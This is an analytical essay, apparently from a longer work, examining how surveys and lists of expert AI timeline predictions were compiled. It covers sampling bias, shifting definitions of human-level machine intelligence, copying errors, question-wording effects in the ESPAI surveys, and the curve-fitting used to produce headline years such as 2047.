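The removal of Michie's 1972 survey, whose median answer was 50 years, also affects this result. If the survey were restored as a single entry, six of the seven early predictions would be below the median, and the probability of at least six falling below it by chance is about 6%. AI Impacts calls the survey substantial evidence that researchers of the time were not especially optimistic, since it covers 63 people instead of six. However, the survey seems to have offered them no option between 20 and 50 years.

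The early record also lacks many of the pessimists. Armstrong observed in *AI timeline predictions* that people in the early days of computing were quite willing to call AI impossible. "Impossible" isn't a date, so their views were never entered. Later sceptics were more likely to say "in a century or two", which does count as an entry. Six optimistic statements are therefore poor evidence that the field was optimistic.

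### People who volunteer and people who are asked

Any collection of public statements can miss pessimists, because someone who expects AI in ten years has more reason to write about it than someone who expects it in a hundred. AI Impacts imagines ten people who each write a book about 2050 and each expect AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it, but the other five may have no reason to. The ten books would then contain five predictions with a median around 2025, although the median for all ten writers is 2050.

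Surveys should suffer less from this. People usually agree to take part before they see the question, and answering is quick and mostly anonymous. If volunteering does favour early dates, surveys should give later ones than public statements by similar people. Armstrong and Sotala had reported such a difference, but AI Impacts objected that they were comparing a survey from 1973 with statements mostly from recent decades. It made its own rough comparison by matching each survey with the group in the MIRI dataset that most resembled its respondents:

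| Survey | Main respondents | Median of similar statements | Survey median | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel's interviews | AI researchers | 2051 | 2062 | +11 |
| Kruel's interviews | AGI researchers | 2033 | 2031 | −2 |
| AGI-09 conference | AGI researchers | 2033 | 2040 | +7 |
| Bainbridge | Others | 2062 | 2085 | +23 |

Three more surveys had mixed respondents, so AI Impacts could compare them only with a range of years, and all three fell within it. One of them, the AI@50 conference survey, was entered as 2056, but AI Impacts elsewhere gives the survey's median as later than 2056, so the comparison treats a lower bound as an estimate.

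AI Impacts concluded that surveys give dates "on the order of a decade later", and the four differences in the table average almost ten years. But the last row is doubtful because it uses 2062 as the median for "others", while the same page gives 2101 as that group's median since 2000. The group has only six predictions, so its middle two dates may be decades apart, which might explain the two figures. With 2101, the Bainbridge survey is 16 years earlier than the statements instead of 23 years later, and the average of the four differences falls to zero.

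The two rows for Alexander Kruel's interviews have another problem. AI Impacts counted the interviews both as a survey and as public statements, so each row partly compares the same answers with themselves. Only the AGI-09 row avoids both problems, and it shows a difference of seven years. We have good reasons to expect volunteers to give earlier dates, but we can't tell from these data how much earlier.

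A survey also doesn't correct for optimists being more likely to enter the field. According to AI Impacts, 80% of the surveys it had recorded were aimed at AI or AGI researchers, and about half of those were aimed at AGI researchers in particular. Even if every researcher surveyed had replied, the median prediction could still have been too early.

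## Small expert surveys and the lists that pool them

The surveys in AI Impacts' comparison asked about different events, and several had very few respondents. Reviews of the subject tend to list them together anyway, with one year beside each. Here are five of them, with the event that each group had to date:

| Survey | Who answered | Event to be dated | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michie's poll, 1972 | about 62 of 67 British and American computer scientists | a computer with the intelligence of a human adult | 50 years away (2022) |
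| AI@50, 2006 | 123 people at a Dartmouth College conference | machines that can simulate every aspect of human intelligence | later than 2056 |
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 people at a conference on AGI | passing a Turing test; passing a third-grade exam; doing Nobel-level research | 2040; 2030; 2045 |
| Future of Humanity Institute, 2011 | 35 people at its Winter Intelligence Conference | human-level machine intelligence, if no global catastrophe halts progress | 2050 |
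| Kruel's interviews, 2011–12 | AI researchers; AGI researchers | human-level AI | 2062; 2031 |

Michie's poll is the oldest and the worst documented. Michie (1973) gave it a graph and a few sentences near the end of a long article, *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, where he wrote that without anything objective, one could only "record samples of subjective opinion". According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, it isn't clear whether Michie ran the poll.

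Müller and Bostrom turned the graph into a table of percentages: 0% for five years, 1% for ten, 17% for twenty, 19% for fifty and 25% for more than fifty. These add up to only 62%, and the figures make much better sense as numbers of people. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, gives 63 respondents, so a few of the 67 presumably skipped this question. On that reading, 40% of those who answered expected to wait more than fifty years, not 25%.

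*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) wrongly states that Michie polled people attending a lecture series at University College London. Michie's article was based on that series, but the series had nothing to do with the choice of respondents. Grace also noticed that the MIRI dataset apparently contained the poll twice, the second time under the names of Firschein and Coles, who had only mentioned it in their own paper.

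At AI@50, held fifty years after the Dartmouth meeting that launched the field, 123 people voted with wireless devices. Fifty chose "never" and another fifty chose "more than 50 years". The share choosing "never" depended heavily on the question. On the same day, 19 of 89 voters (21%) thought we would never understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought, and 15 of 110 (14%) thought the same of its architecture. Someone who sees "after 2056" in a list can't tell that two in five voters chose "never".

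The AGI-09 survey has three medians because Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel asked about three milestones. AI Impacts uses 2040, the median for the Turing test. A compiler who thought Nobel-level research was the better stand-in for human-level AI would have entered 2045. The 2011 survey drew on many of the same people and got 2050, which Müller and Bostrom took as a sign that the second group was slightly more cautious. The gap is weak evidence of that, because the surveys had only 21 and 35 respondents and asked different questions.

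Kruel's interviews have no useful single median, because the AGI researchers and the other AI researchers were 31 years apart.

### The four groups behind 2040

Müller and Bostrom's own survey, probably the most quoted of the early ones, has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Beginning in November 2012, they sent a short online questionnaire to four groups. The PT-AI group had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, and many of them were sceptical of claims about easy progress. The AGI group came from two conferences held together in Oxford in December 2012. The EETN group came from the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers. The TOP100 group were the hundred most cited living authors in AI, who were older than most academics and often American.

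All were to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to give the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "high-level machine intelligence". These are the results for 50%:

| Group | Invited | Answered | Share of all invited | Share of all answers | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 88 | 43 | 16% | 25% | 2048 |
| AGI | 111 | 72 | 20% | 42% | 2040 |
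| EETN | about 250 | 26 | 46% | 15% | 2050 |
| TOP100 | 100 | 29 | 18% | 17% | 2050 |
| All | 549 | 170 | 100% | 100% | 2040 |

The AGI group made up a fifth of the people invited but more than two fifths of those who answered, while the Greek association's share fell from nearly half to 15%. Much of this is because the people invited through conferences had links to Müller and Bostrom. Müller had organised the Thessaloniki conference, and the two of them had organised or hosted the Oxford ones, where they also announced the poll. Of the 199 people invited through these conferences, 58% answered, compared with 16% of the other 350, most of whom had probably never heard of Müller or Bostrom.

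The people who answered most readily also gave the earliest dates. Without the AGI group, 72 respondents from one conference, the pooled median would have been between 2048 and 2050, eight to ten years later, because a pooled median can't lie outside the range of its groups' medians.

Keeping the AGI group but giving it less weight has a smaller effect, though the medians alone aren't enough to calculate its exact size. As a rough guide, weighting the four medians by number of answers gives an average of about 2045, and weighting them by number of people invited gives about 2048. The true pooled median is earlier than both, which is possible because the median of everyone's answers needn't match an average of group medians. People also tend to answer in round years. If many people in the other three groups said 2030 or 2040, the pooled median could be 2040 even though most others in those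 groups gave later dates.

2040 is the correct median of the answers that Müller and Bostrom received, but the mix of people who gave them exists only in this survey. The TOP100's 2050 is the better figure to quote for what leading AI researchers thought in 2013, with the warning that it comes from only 29 people. The paper's abstract gives "2040-2050", which covers all four groups and is the more careful summary.

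The 170 answers came from fewer than 170 people, because some people belonged to more than one group. Müller and Bostrom sent them the questionnaire once but counted their answers in each group. The group totals add up to exactly 170, so the pooled figures evidently include the repeats. They couldn't check for overlap with EETN, whose members they reached only through a mailing list. They don't report how many people they counted twice. They also call the roughly 550 people they invited "participants", which could lead a reader to think the survey was three times as large as it was.

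### Who said "never", and who said nothing

Only seven of the 170 answers for the 50% year were "never", so leaving them out barely changes the median. Leaving them out matters more for the 90% year, where 28 answers were "never" and the median of 2075 is the middle of the other 142. If "never" were ranked after every year, the median would be the year by which about 60% of those 142 answers fall, which is probably later than 2075.

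Answers to an earlier question in the same survey suggest that there were more than seven doubters. About thirty respondents (17.8%) ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim" when asked which research approaches might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence. Unless they skipped the question about dates, more than twenty of them must then have named a year in which the chance of success would reach 50%. Perhaps they meant that no single method would be enough, or were clicking quickly. Either way, the inconsistency is a reason not to rely heavily on anyone's exact year.

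Others refused to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker in Thessaloniki and a lifelong critic of AI, called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom worried about this and tried to find out what the people who hadn't answered thought. They picked 28 of them at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from the TOP100, and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did. The two from the TOP100 expected AI earlier than their group's median, and the one from PT-AI expected it later.

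Müller and Bostrom concluded that they had found no support for the worry that non-respondents would give later dates. This is literally true, but they could hardly have found any with this check, because three people are too few and the 25 who ignored even a personal appeal are the most likely to share Dreyfus's view.

### One name for two events

Müller and Bostrom avoided the terms "artificial general intelligence" and "human-level" because each belonged to a particular camp and might put others off. They coined "high-level machine intelligence" and defined it as the ability to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. One expert asked what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later wished they had specified whether "most" meant most kinds of profession or the professions in which most people work.

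The later ESPAI surveys kept the name "HLMI" but asked about every task instead of most professions. A list with an "HLMI" column can therefore mix two milestones, one much harder to reach than the other.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues measured how much a difference of this kind can matter, although that wasn't their main purpose. In the summer of 2018 they recruited people at three AI conferences and got 164 complete responses. Each person dated several milestones, defined by the share of paid human tasks that AI could do at least as well as a typical human. The median waits for a 50% chance were:

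| Share of tasks | Many specialised systems together | One broadly capable system |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 years | not asked |
| 90% | 25 years | 32.5 years |
| 99% | 50 years | 50 years |

On the same day, the same people estimated that AI was ten years from doing half of all tasks and fifty years from doing nearly all of them. The "most professions" definition of HLMI is closer to the top of this table, while the "every task" definition is beyond the bottom. The milestones don't exactly match either definition, so we can't use the table to convert one into the other. But a difference of one or two decades between Müller and Bostrom's median and a later survey's could come entirely from the change in definition.

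Respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey estimated when there would be a 50% chance of machines doing most professions. At the end of the paper, Müller and Bostrom described the result more loosely, as a view that AI would "reach overall human ability" with a probability of over 50% by 2040–50.

The paper's arXiv date can also mislead readers. The survey answers are from 2012 and 2013. A short version of the paper came out in 2014 and the full version in a 2016 book, but the copy on the preprint server arXiv is dated August 2025. Readers who rely on the arXiv date will mistake opinions formed almost ten years before ChatGPT for current ones.

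### Copies of the survey

AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* differs from the paper in two places. It gives the response rate for PT-AI as 43%, but the paper has 49%. Forty-three is the number of people who answered, so somebody probably copied the wrong figure. The more important error is in the TOP100 row, which has the combined group's dates (2022, 2040 and 2075) instead of 2024, 2050 and 2070.

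AI Impacts took the table from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and either Bostrom or AI Impacts could have made the mistake. The mistake makes the most cited researchers' median a decade earlier. It also hides the weakness of the pooled figure, because two of the four groups now seem to agree on 2040 and the AGI group no longer stands out.

The wiki copy of AI Impacts' *muller and bostrom ai progress poll* gives the date of its last change, 21 September 2022, and the wiki lists recent changes, so readers can tell how old a version is. AI Impacts warns that it continues to add predictions to its edited MIRI dataset and fix errors, so the current spreadsheet may not match the published description. Anyone who quotes a median from that spreadsheet should also record the date they viewed it.

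### Thousands of "predictions"

Newer collections are far larger. One by Cem Dilmegani of the technology analysis firm AIMultiple covers about 8,600 predictions made between 2009 and 2023. Live Science's news report on it, *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026*, introduces the predictions as "thousands of expert opinions" from scientists, AI experts and entrepreneurs.

The size of the total depends on what counts as one prediction. Armstrong entered a whole survey as a single prediction, and a list made that way would fall far short of 8,600, so the total must come mostly from counting each respondent separately. Even then, AGI-09, the 2011 survey and Müller and Bostrom's survey together contribute only 226 answers, less than 3% of the total. The 2023 wave of ESPAI had 2,778 respondents, and if the list counts each of them once, it supplies about a third of the total.

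This isn't necessarily a fault, because a survey of thousands should count for more than an entrepreneur's remark in an interview. But readers could take "8,600 predictions" to mean 8,600 separate pieces of evidence, when a third of them would share one questionnaire, with one definition and one set of recruiting decisions. If the wording of that questionnaire pushed people towards later dates, it would affect all of those predictions. Researchers who answered more than one wave of a survey would also count more than once.

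Live Science also reports that the new analysis cuts twenty years off previous predictions. But when a compiler adds a big survey to a list or drops an old one, the list's median forecast can move by years even if nobody has changed their mind.

The definition shifts within the article. It describes AGI as a system with superhuman intelligence, which is a higher bar than doing most jobs as well as a typical person. The line under the headline is about the "singularity", which usually means runaway progress after AI overtakes people. The headline's year, 2026, is the early end of the range. A collection of dates can't support the article's opening statement that AGI is a matter of "when, not if", because it leaves out everyone who answers "never", as 41% of voters did at AI@50.

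A more careful overview can still conflate different events. Sarma and colleagues, whose RAND review compares surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, define AGI as the ability to do most economically valuable work. They note that this differs from the surveys' HLMI and that estimates vary enormously with the definition. But they describe full automation of labor as requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability, while the survey's definition requires only that people could build the machines. A reader who trusts their summary would attribute the long wait for full automation to slow adoption, which the respondents weren't supposed to consider. Language models drafted most of the review, and human researchers directed the work and checked the facts.

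Sarma and colleagues put more weight on the direction of change than on any single year. They point out that surveys, markets and models have all moved towards earlier dates, and argue that agreement between independent methods strengthens the signal. Looking at direction is a good way to deal with mixed definitions. If each series keeps its own definition, we can compare how the series moved even when their levels aren't comparable. The independence of the methods is more doubtful, because survey respondents and forecasters have watched the same AI models improve and read many of the same forecasts. They can therefore agree even when they are all overreacting.

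### What Metaculus asks

Many overviews put a figure from Metaculus next to the surveys. Metaculus is a website that combines volunteers' forecasts of future events. So that forecasts can be scored, every question has resolution criteria, which are rules for deciding whether and when the event has happened. HLMI would be hard to score this way, because someone would have to go through every task to show that machines can do it more cheaply than people.

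Metaculus instead made lists of tests. Its question on "weakly general" AI, which opened in 2020, required a single system to pass a version of the Turing test, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam), learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, and score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which changing one phrase changes what a pronoun refers to. Michie's 1973 article discusses the original pair, in which councilmen refuse some women a permit because "they" feared violence or because "they" advocated revolution. A second, more demanding question from the same year added a longer and more hostile Turing test, harder exams in many subjects and in programming, and the robotic task of assembling a detailed model car from instructions.

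A system might meet the weak criteria and still be unable to do most jobs. The strong question would stay open if AI did all the world's office work but could not assemble the model car. It would also stay open if a system could pass every test but nobody ran them, because only the date of a public demonstration or announcement counts. Forecasters therefore have to guess which tests developers will choose to run and how Metaculus will interpret its rules.

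Another difference is the requirement of a single system. HLMI allows one machine to drive and another to do the accounts. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey, requiring one broadly capable system added seven and a half years to the median predicted wait at 90% of tasks and nothing at 99%.

According to Sarma and colleagues, Metaculus forecasts for the weak and strong thresholds have fallen from about fifty years away to about five, even where the criteria include robotics. They give 2047 for HLMI, based on a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The Metaculus dates are more than a decade earlier, and some of that gap may reflect greater optimism among the forecasters. But the two groups were dating different events, and the forecasters had also seen about two more years of progress when they answered.

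## The large surveys of AI researchers: who answered and what they were asked

The 2047 date for HLMI comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a questionnaire that AI Impacts and its collaborators send to people who have recently published research on AI. The main questions have hardly changed since 2016. Three waves have published results:

| Wave | Who received it | Answered | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
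|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2015 authors at two conferences | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 or 2138 |
| 2022 | half of the 2021 authors at the same two | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2022 authors at six venues | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The table has two years for FAOL in 2016 because Grace and colleagues give 2136 in their text and 2138 in an appendix.

The two original conferences were NeurIPS and ICML, both leading machine learning meetings. In 2022 AI Impacts wrote to only a random half of their authors, because it was sharing the addresses with another survey. In 2023 it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and wrote to everyone it could find. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that it had addresses for 20,066 authors, that 18,459 of those addresses worked, and that 2,778 people answered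 at least one question. About 95% of those people finished the questionnaire. AI Impacts added the words "at least one question" to that page only in July 2025, so earlier readers could have taken 2,778 for the number of finished questionnaires.

The wider pool doesn't seem to have affected the results much. In 2023 the 50% dates from the old and new venues differed by about three months for HLMI and about six years for FAOL, far less than the 13 and 48 years by which those dates had moved earlier since 2022.

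Before the main mailing, AI Impacts offered $50 to 1,003 randomly chosen authors and nothing to another 1,003. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts then offered everyone $50. The questionnaire took a median of 16 minutes.

No respondent saw all the questions. The software randomly chose which questions each person got, and which version if a question had several. For example, 1,714 people gave usable answers about HLMI and a different 774 gave usable answers about FAOL, so the 2047 date rests on 1,714 people's answers, not 2,778. Because random assignment makes large groups alike to begin with, if two of them give very different answers, the difference must come from the questions.

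### What the bias checks can detect

Random assignment doesn't correct for differences between the people who replied and the 85% who didn't. To measure those differences, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. People in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate.

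The shortage of people from Asia should have made the dates slightly too late, because respondents who took their first degree there expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. They made up about 39% of those who answered the HLMI question and gave a region, but would have made up about 46% if they had responded at the average rate. Those seven extra percentage points would bring the combined date forward by less than a year.

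The check can only detect differences that appear in public records, and opinions about AI timelines mostly don't. Two researchers with the same employer, career length and citation count may disagree completely about HLMI. If the one who finds the question interesting is more likely to reply, comparing their careers won't reveal it.

Grace and colleagues tried to address this by asking respondents how much they had previously thought about the timing of HLMI. Only 7.6% said "a great deal", which limits how far enthusiasts could have skewed the median. Even if all of them gave the earliest dates and none belonged in the sample, removing them would move the median only to what is now the 54th percentile.

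The survey doesn't measure what share of non-respondents are enthusiasts. If it is 2%, compared with 7.6% of respondents, the sample is skewed, though not by much. People who think HLMI is a silly idea may also have thrown the invitation away, and the answers of the 15% who responded can't show how many did.

The payment experiment could have provided direct evidence that reluctant researchers think differently, if the extra people attracted by $50 gave different dates from those willing to answer for nothing. But there may have been too few answers to tell, because each group had roughly a thousand invitations and only some respondents got the HLMI question. Grace and colleagues report how the payment affected the response rate but not how it affected the forecasts.

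### A year or a probability

Half of the people asked about HLMI gave the years by which they thought it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving (fixed probabilities), and the other half gave the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years (fixed years).

Respondents asked to name a year put the 50% chance a median of 20 years away. Those asked to name a probability gave a median of 50% for 40 years away. These medians are comparable because if half of a group give at least 50% for 40 years ahead, then half of them must expect to reach 50% within 40 years. The same population, asked about the same event on the same days, therefore put the 50% chance either 20 or 40 years away, depending on whether the question asked for a year or a probability.

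The gap between the two versions is about as large after Grace and colleagues fit curves to the answers and average them. The fixed-probabilities version then gives 17 years and the fixed-years version gives 34, so ESPAI's headline year would have been 2040 using only the first and 2057 using only the second. The published 2047 comes from pooling both, and Grace and colleagues say they don't know which version is more accurate. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) re-examines the curve fitting and averaging.

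Pooling the answers is reasonable when there is no reason to prefer either version of the question, but the average still depends on the wording. Adding a third version might have changed it.

One possible explanation is that the years in the question act as a hint. Someone who sees "10, 20 and 40 years" may take these to be the sensible range and spread their probabilities across it. If so, the choice of years affects the answers. The other fixed-years questions used 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues explain in a footnote that the 40 in the HLMI question got into an earlier survey by accident, and that they kept it so that the waves would stay comparable. That was defensible, since changing it in 2023 would have made it harder to tell whether opinions had moved.

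The wording effect also distorts comparisons between waves much less than it distorts any single date, because each wave used both versions. Among people who had to name a year, the trimmed mean wait for a 50% chance of HLMI, which ignores the most extreme answers, fell by about 12 years between 2022 and 2023, give or take roughly five. The shift towards earlier dates therefore appears within a single wording, although the dates themselves remain uncertain by decades.

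### Every task or every occupation

Asking about full automation of labor (FAOL) rather than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) changes the forecast much more. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 24 years and of FAOL within 93 years.

HLMI covers every task, and FAOL covers every occupation. Both questions exclude jobs in which being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. FAOL should therefore come no later than HLMI, or at most very slightly later, but respondents in all three waves put it more than sixty years later.

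Nobody answered both questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. But respondents were assigned to groups at random, so if everyone had answered both, a great many would presumably have given inconsistent dates.

Grace and colleagues do not know the reason. The two blocks of questions differed in several other ways:

| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | science continues without major disruption | none stated |
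| Questions just before it | none about particular jobs | when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then a job likely to be among the last |
| Years in the fixed-years version | 10, 20, 40 | 10, 20, 50 |

The missing assumption can't explain much of the gap by itself. Suppose respondents held the same view of HLMI and FAOL, but saw a 10% chance of a disaster that would stop AI for good. Their 50% date for FAOL would then be the date at which the HLMI forecast reaches about 56%, which is later, but surely not 69 years later. To produce a gap that large, they would have to think a permanent collapse of science quite likely.

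The preceding questions seem a more promising explanation. People who have just tried to think of the hardest job to automate have a specific obstacle in mind when they estimate a date for automating everything. People who get the HLMI question may picture general cleverness without thinking of any particular difficult task. Respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics as likely to be among the last automated (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77) and health care (56), so many of them were thinking of work close to their own.

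The preprint gives two more possible explanations, which came up when the researchers tested the questions on people. Respondents may associate "occupation" with physical work and "task" with desk work. Some may also have estimated when employers would actually replace people, despite the instruction. AI Impacts could test most of these explanations by moving the assumption or the job questions from one block to the other for a random group of respondents.

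The forecasts are much closer at the early end, where respondents gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037. Respondents to the two questions disagree more about how long AI might take if it doesn't arrive soon.

A third set of questions asked researchers how far their own specialty had come towards human level since they joined it, and how long that had taken. At a constant rate, the median specialty would reach human level in 19 years, which is close to the HLMI forecast and mildly supports the earlier date. But a specialty such as speech recognition can reach human level long before machines can do everything, and Grace and colleagues say that no particular share of specialties would amount to HLMI.

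### The dispute over the method

In 2024, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that several researchers thought the 2023 survey was slanted. Most of their objections were to the questions about human extinction. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied to these and other criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. Much of the exchange also applies to the timeline questions.

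Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation, as she generally does when strangers email asking her to do more work. She suspected that the survey mostly reached junior people and those "keen to have their voices heard". She was right about the junior people, since authors with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average. Grace and colleagues found no significant link between citations and HLMI dates, but they compared groups of only 53 to 63 people, too few to detect anything but a large difference.

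Grace replies that 15% is a normal response rate. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median of 26%, but suggested a rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A larger survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues had a 4% response rate. These comparisons answer the charge that the rate was unusually low, but they don't show that the 15% who responded are typical, because a normal response rate can still produce a biased sample.

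Her evidence on people who left partway is stronger. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. If many others did the same, the results would be missing the survey's critics. But only 492 of the 3,270 people who opened the 2023 questionnaire left without answering anything. Even if all 492 would have given later dates than every respondent, including them would move the median to the current 59th percentile. Of those who did respond, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it.

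The 2022 survey had a higher drop-out rate, with only 536 of its 738 respondents (73%) finishing. Grace's reply covers the 2023 survey and describes the other waves as very similar, which is fair for the questions but not for the drop-out rate. People who cite the fall in the forecast from 2060 to 2047 are relying on both the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

About 15,000 people with working addresses never opened the questionnaire. Grace argues that few of them could have been avoiding particular questions, because the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. However, it also linked to earlier surveys and named the researchers and their institutions. In 2022 AI Impacts tried different logos and affiliations and saw no systematic effect on the response rate, although Grace admits that this was not a careful experiment. In the 2024 wave, people who didn't want to take part could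 say why. Twelve did, and two of them mentioned disapproving of where such research leads.

Grace also found that respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 5% to human extinction or a similar disaster, the same as respondents overall. So that result did not come from people with a special interest in the danger. She gives no such comparison for HLMI dates, though respondents were also asked how much they had thought about those.

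The figures in one table of the published paper, which seem to cast doubt on her point, can't be right as labelled. In the table, 71% of people who had thought a lot about the subject gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of more than 10%, compared with 34% of people who had thought little. Those percentages amount to about 1,000 people, but only about 1,030 of all respondents gave a chance of 10% or more. That would leave almost nobody from the 900 or so who had thought a moderate amount. The figures would fit much better if the cut-off were 5%.

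Dietterich's main complaint was that the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some told people to assume HLMI would be built. The timeline questions did not require that assumption. Respondents could answer "never", and the researchers kept those answers. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who took part and regretted it, objected that the scenarios were vague about what the AI could do. This objection also applies to the timeline questions, and the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts suggests it has some merit. Grace says that AI Impacts tested its questions on people who described their thinking aloud, and that it uses several wordings because answers are sensitive to them. Using several wordings is an honest way to expose the problem, but readers still can't tell from the results which date to believe.

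*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, apparently describes the same survey that got the 4% response rate. The UCL team asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and did not treat them as forecasters. Existential risk was not among the ten most common answers. This doesn't contradict ESPAI, because a person can give extinction a 5% chance when asked about it and still mention misinformation first when asked what worries them.

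Dietterich doubted that most respondents had done a careful analysis, and nobody had asked them to justify their numbers. Grace largely accepts this. She lists the inconsistency of experts' predictions first among the survey's weaknesses, and says the forecasts should count as rough estimates. She defends the survey by arguing that policy always depends on guesses about the future, and that the survey disproved the claim that nobody working in AI worries about extinction. The second argument is good, but it doesn't apply to timelines, because rough answers are enough to show that many researchers are worried, while someone planning around 2047 needs the year to be about right.

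Some critics also pointed to funding from sources associated with effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction risk from AI seriously. Grace replied that such funding is easy to get, so researchers have little reason to please funders, and that much of the money was paid to respondents to reduce bias. The questions and anonymised answers are public, which makes it hard to distort the results unnoticed. Funders could still influence which questions a survey asks, but the HLMI and FAOL questions were nearly the same in every wave.

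### The 2019 survey

Zhang and colleagues ran a near-replication. In late 2019 they wrote to 2,652 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 524 (20%) took part. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, almost exactly what ESPAI found in 2016 and 2022.

The definition was slightly easier to meet, since it covered "every or almost every" task that people can do. The team was not wholly independent either, because some of its members had worked on the 2016 survey. It recruited from the same two conferences, so both surveys would have the same bias if researchers there who answer surveys differ from those who don't. The agreement shows that the method gives stable results when different people use it on a new group of authors, but it doesn't show that those results are correct.

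Forty-nine of the people surveyed in 2019 had also answered in 2016, and they are the only researchers in the series known to have answered twice. Their combined 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076. The change was not statistically significant, but with so few people, only a very large change would have been. The later fall to 2047 comes from comparing different groups of people.

### Newer surveys

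AI Impacts ran a fourth wave of ESPAI in 2024 but seems not to have published the results. *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025) asked for something more recent than the 2023 survey, and Grace replied on 30 July 2025 that the new results should be out soon. Her reply to critics that October still said "coming soon". In May 2026, the newest change on AI Impacts' wiki was the clarification from July 2025.

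In another survey of AI researchers, in the news in November 2026, more than half of those questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). This finding is an opinion about policy and provides no new date to compare with 2047.

The latest published ESPAI answers date from October 2023 and are therefore three years old. Researchers then saw a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, which is about to begin. The 50% date moved 13 years between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, to 2047. Quoting 2047 as what AI researchers think now assumes that the date has hardly moved since.

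## Turning thousands of answers into one year

A single year like 2047 depends on how the researchers fit a curve to each respondent's three answers and how they combine the curves. Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 data to see how much these choices matter, and AI Impacts published the reanalysis in December 2024.

### The published calculation

The method dates from the first wave, as Grace, Salvatier and colleagues explain in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They fitted a gamma curve to each person's three points to get a probability for every future year, then took the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year.

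The curves make the raw answers comparable. If one person says "50% in 17 years" and another says "30% within 20 years", we can't average their answers without a probability from each of them for the same year. The target year also changes between survey waves, since "within 20 years" meant 2036 in the first survey and 2043 in the third.

Before combining the answers in 2023, Grace and colleagues threw out 555 of 17,793 because they gave lower probabilities for later years. When a respondent typed "2033" instead of a number of years, the researchers changed it to 10. They recorded "never" as 100 million years, whereas in 2022 they had used the highest number anyone else gave. They report that the exact value made no difference. The paper gives the number of people with falling probabilities as 206 in one passage and 196 in another.

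### Two parameters for three points

A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, a shape *k* and a scale *θ*. The chance of arrival at around *t* years from now is proportional to *t*^(*k*−1) · e^(−*t*/*θ*), and the curve adds up these chances from today onwards. Changing the scale stretches the curve along the time axis. The shape sets the ratios between the years for 10%, 50% and 90%. So once the 10% and 50% years fix both numbers, they also determine the 90% year, regardless of the respondent's own answer for 90%.

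Often this does little harm. Among people asked to name years for HLMI, the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 for 50% and 50 for 90%. A gamma curve through the first two points reaches 90% after about 53 years, close to the 50 they gave. But a respondent might answer 10, 20 and 150 years, perhaps expecting AI either soon or after a very long delay. The curve through the first two of those points reaches 90% after about 35 years and is practically at 100% by year 150.

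The researchers picked the curve with the smallest sum of squared differences between the stated and fitted probabilities at the three points. For the imaginary respondent, a curve that is exact at 10 and 20 years has a total error of (1.00 − 0.90)², or 0.01, the same as for turning a 50% answer into 60%. Any gamma curve that came noticeably closer to the third point would miss the other two by more, so the best fit effectively discards the third answer.

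Adamczewski found real cases like this. One respondent gave a 90% chance for 150 years ahead, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cut the chance of the event taking longer from 10% to 0.02%. By an informal estimate, more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. In the examples where the curve missed a point completely, that point was always the 10% or the 90% answer, not the 50% one.

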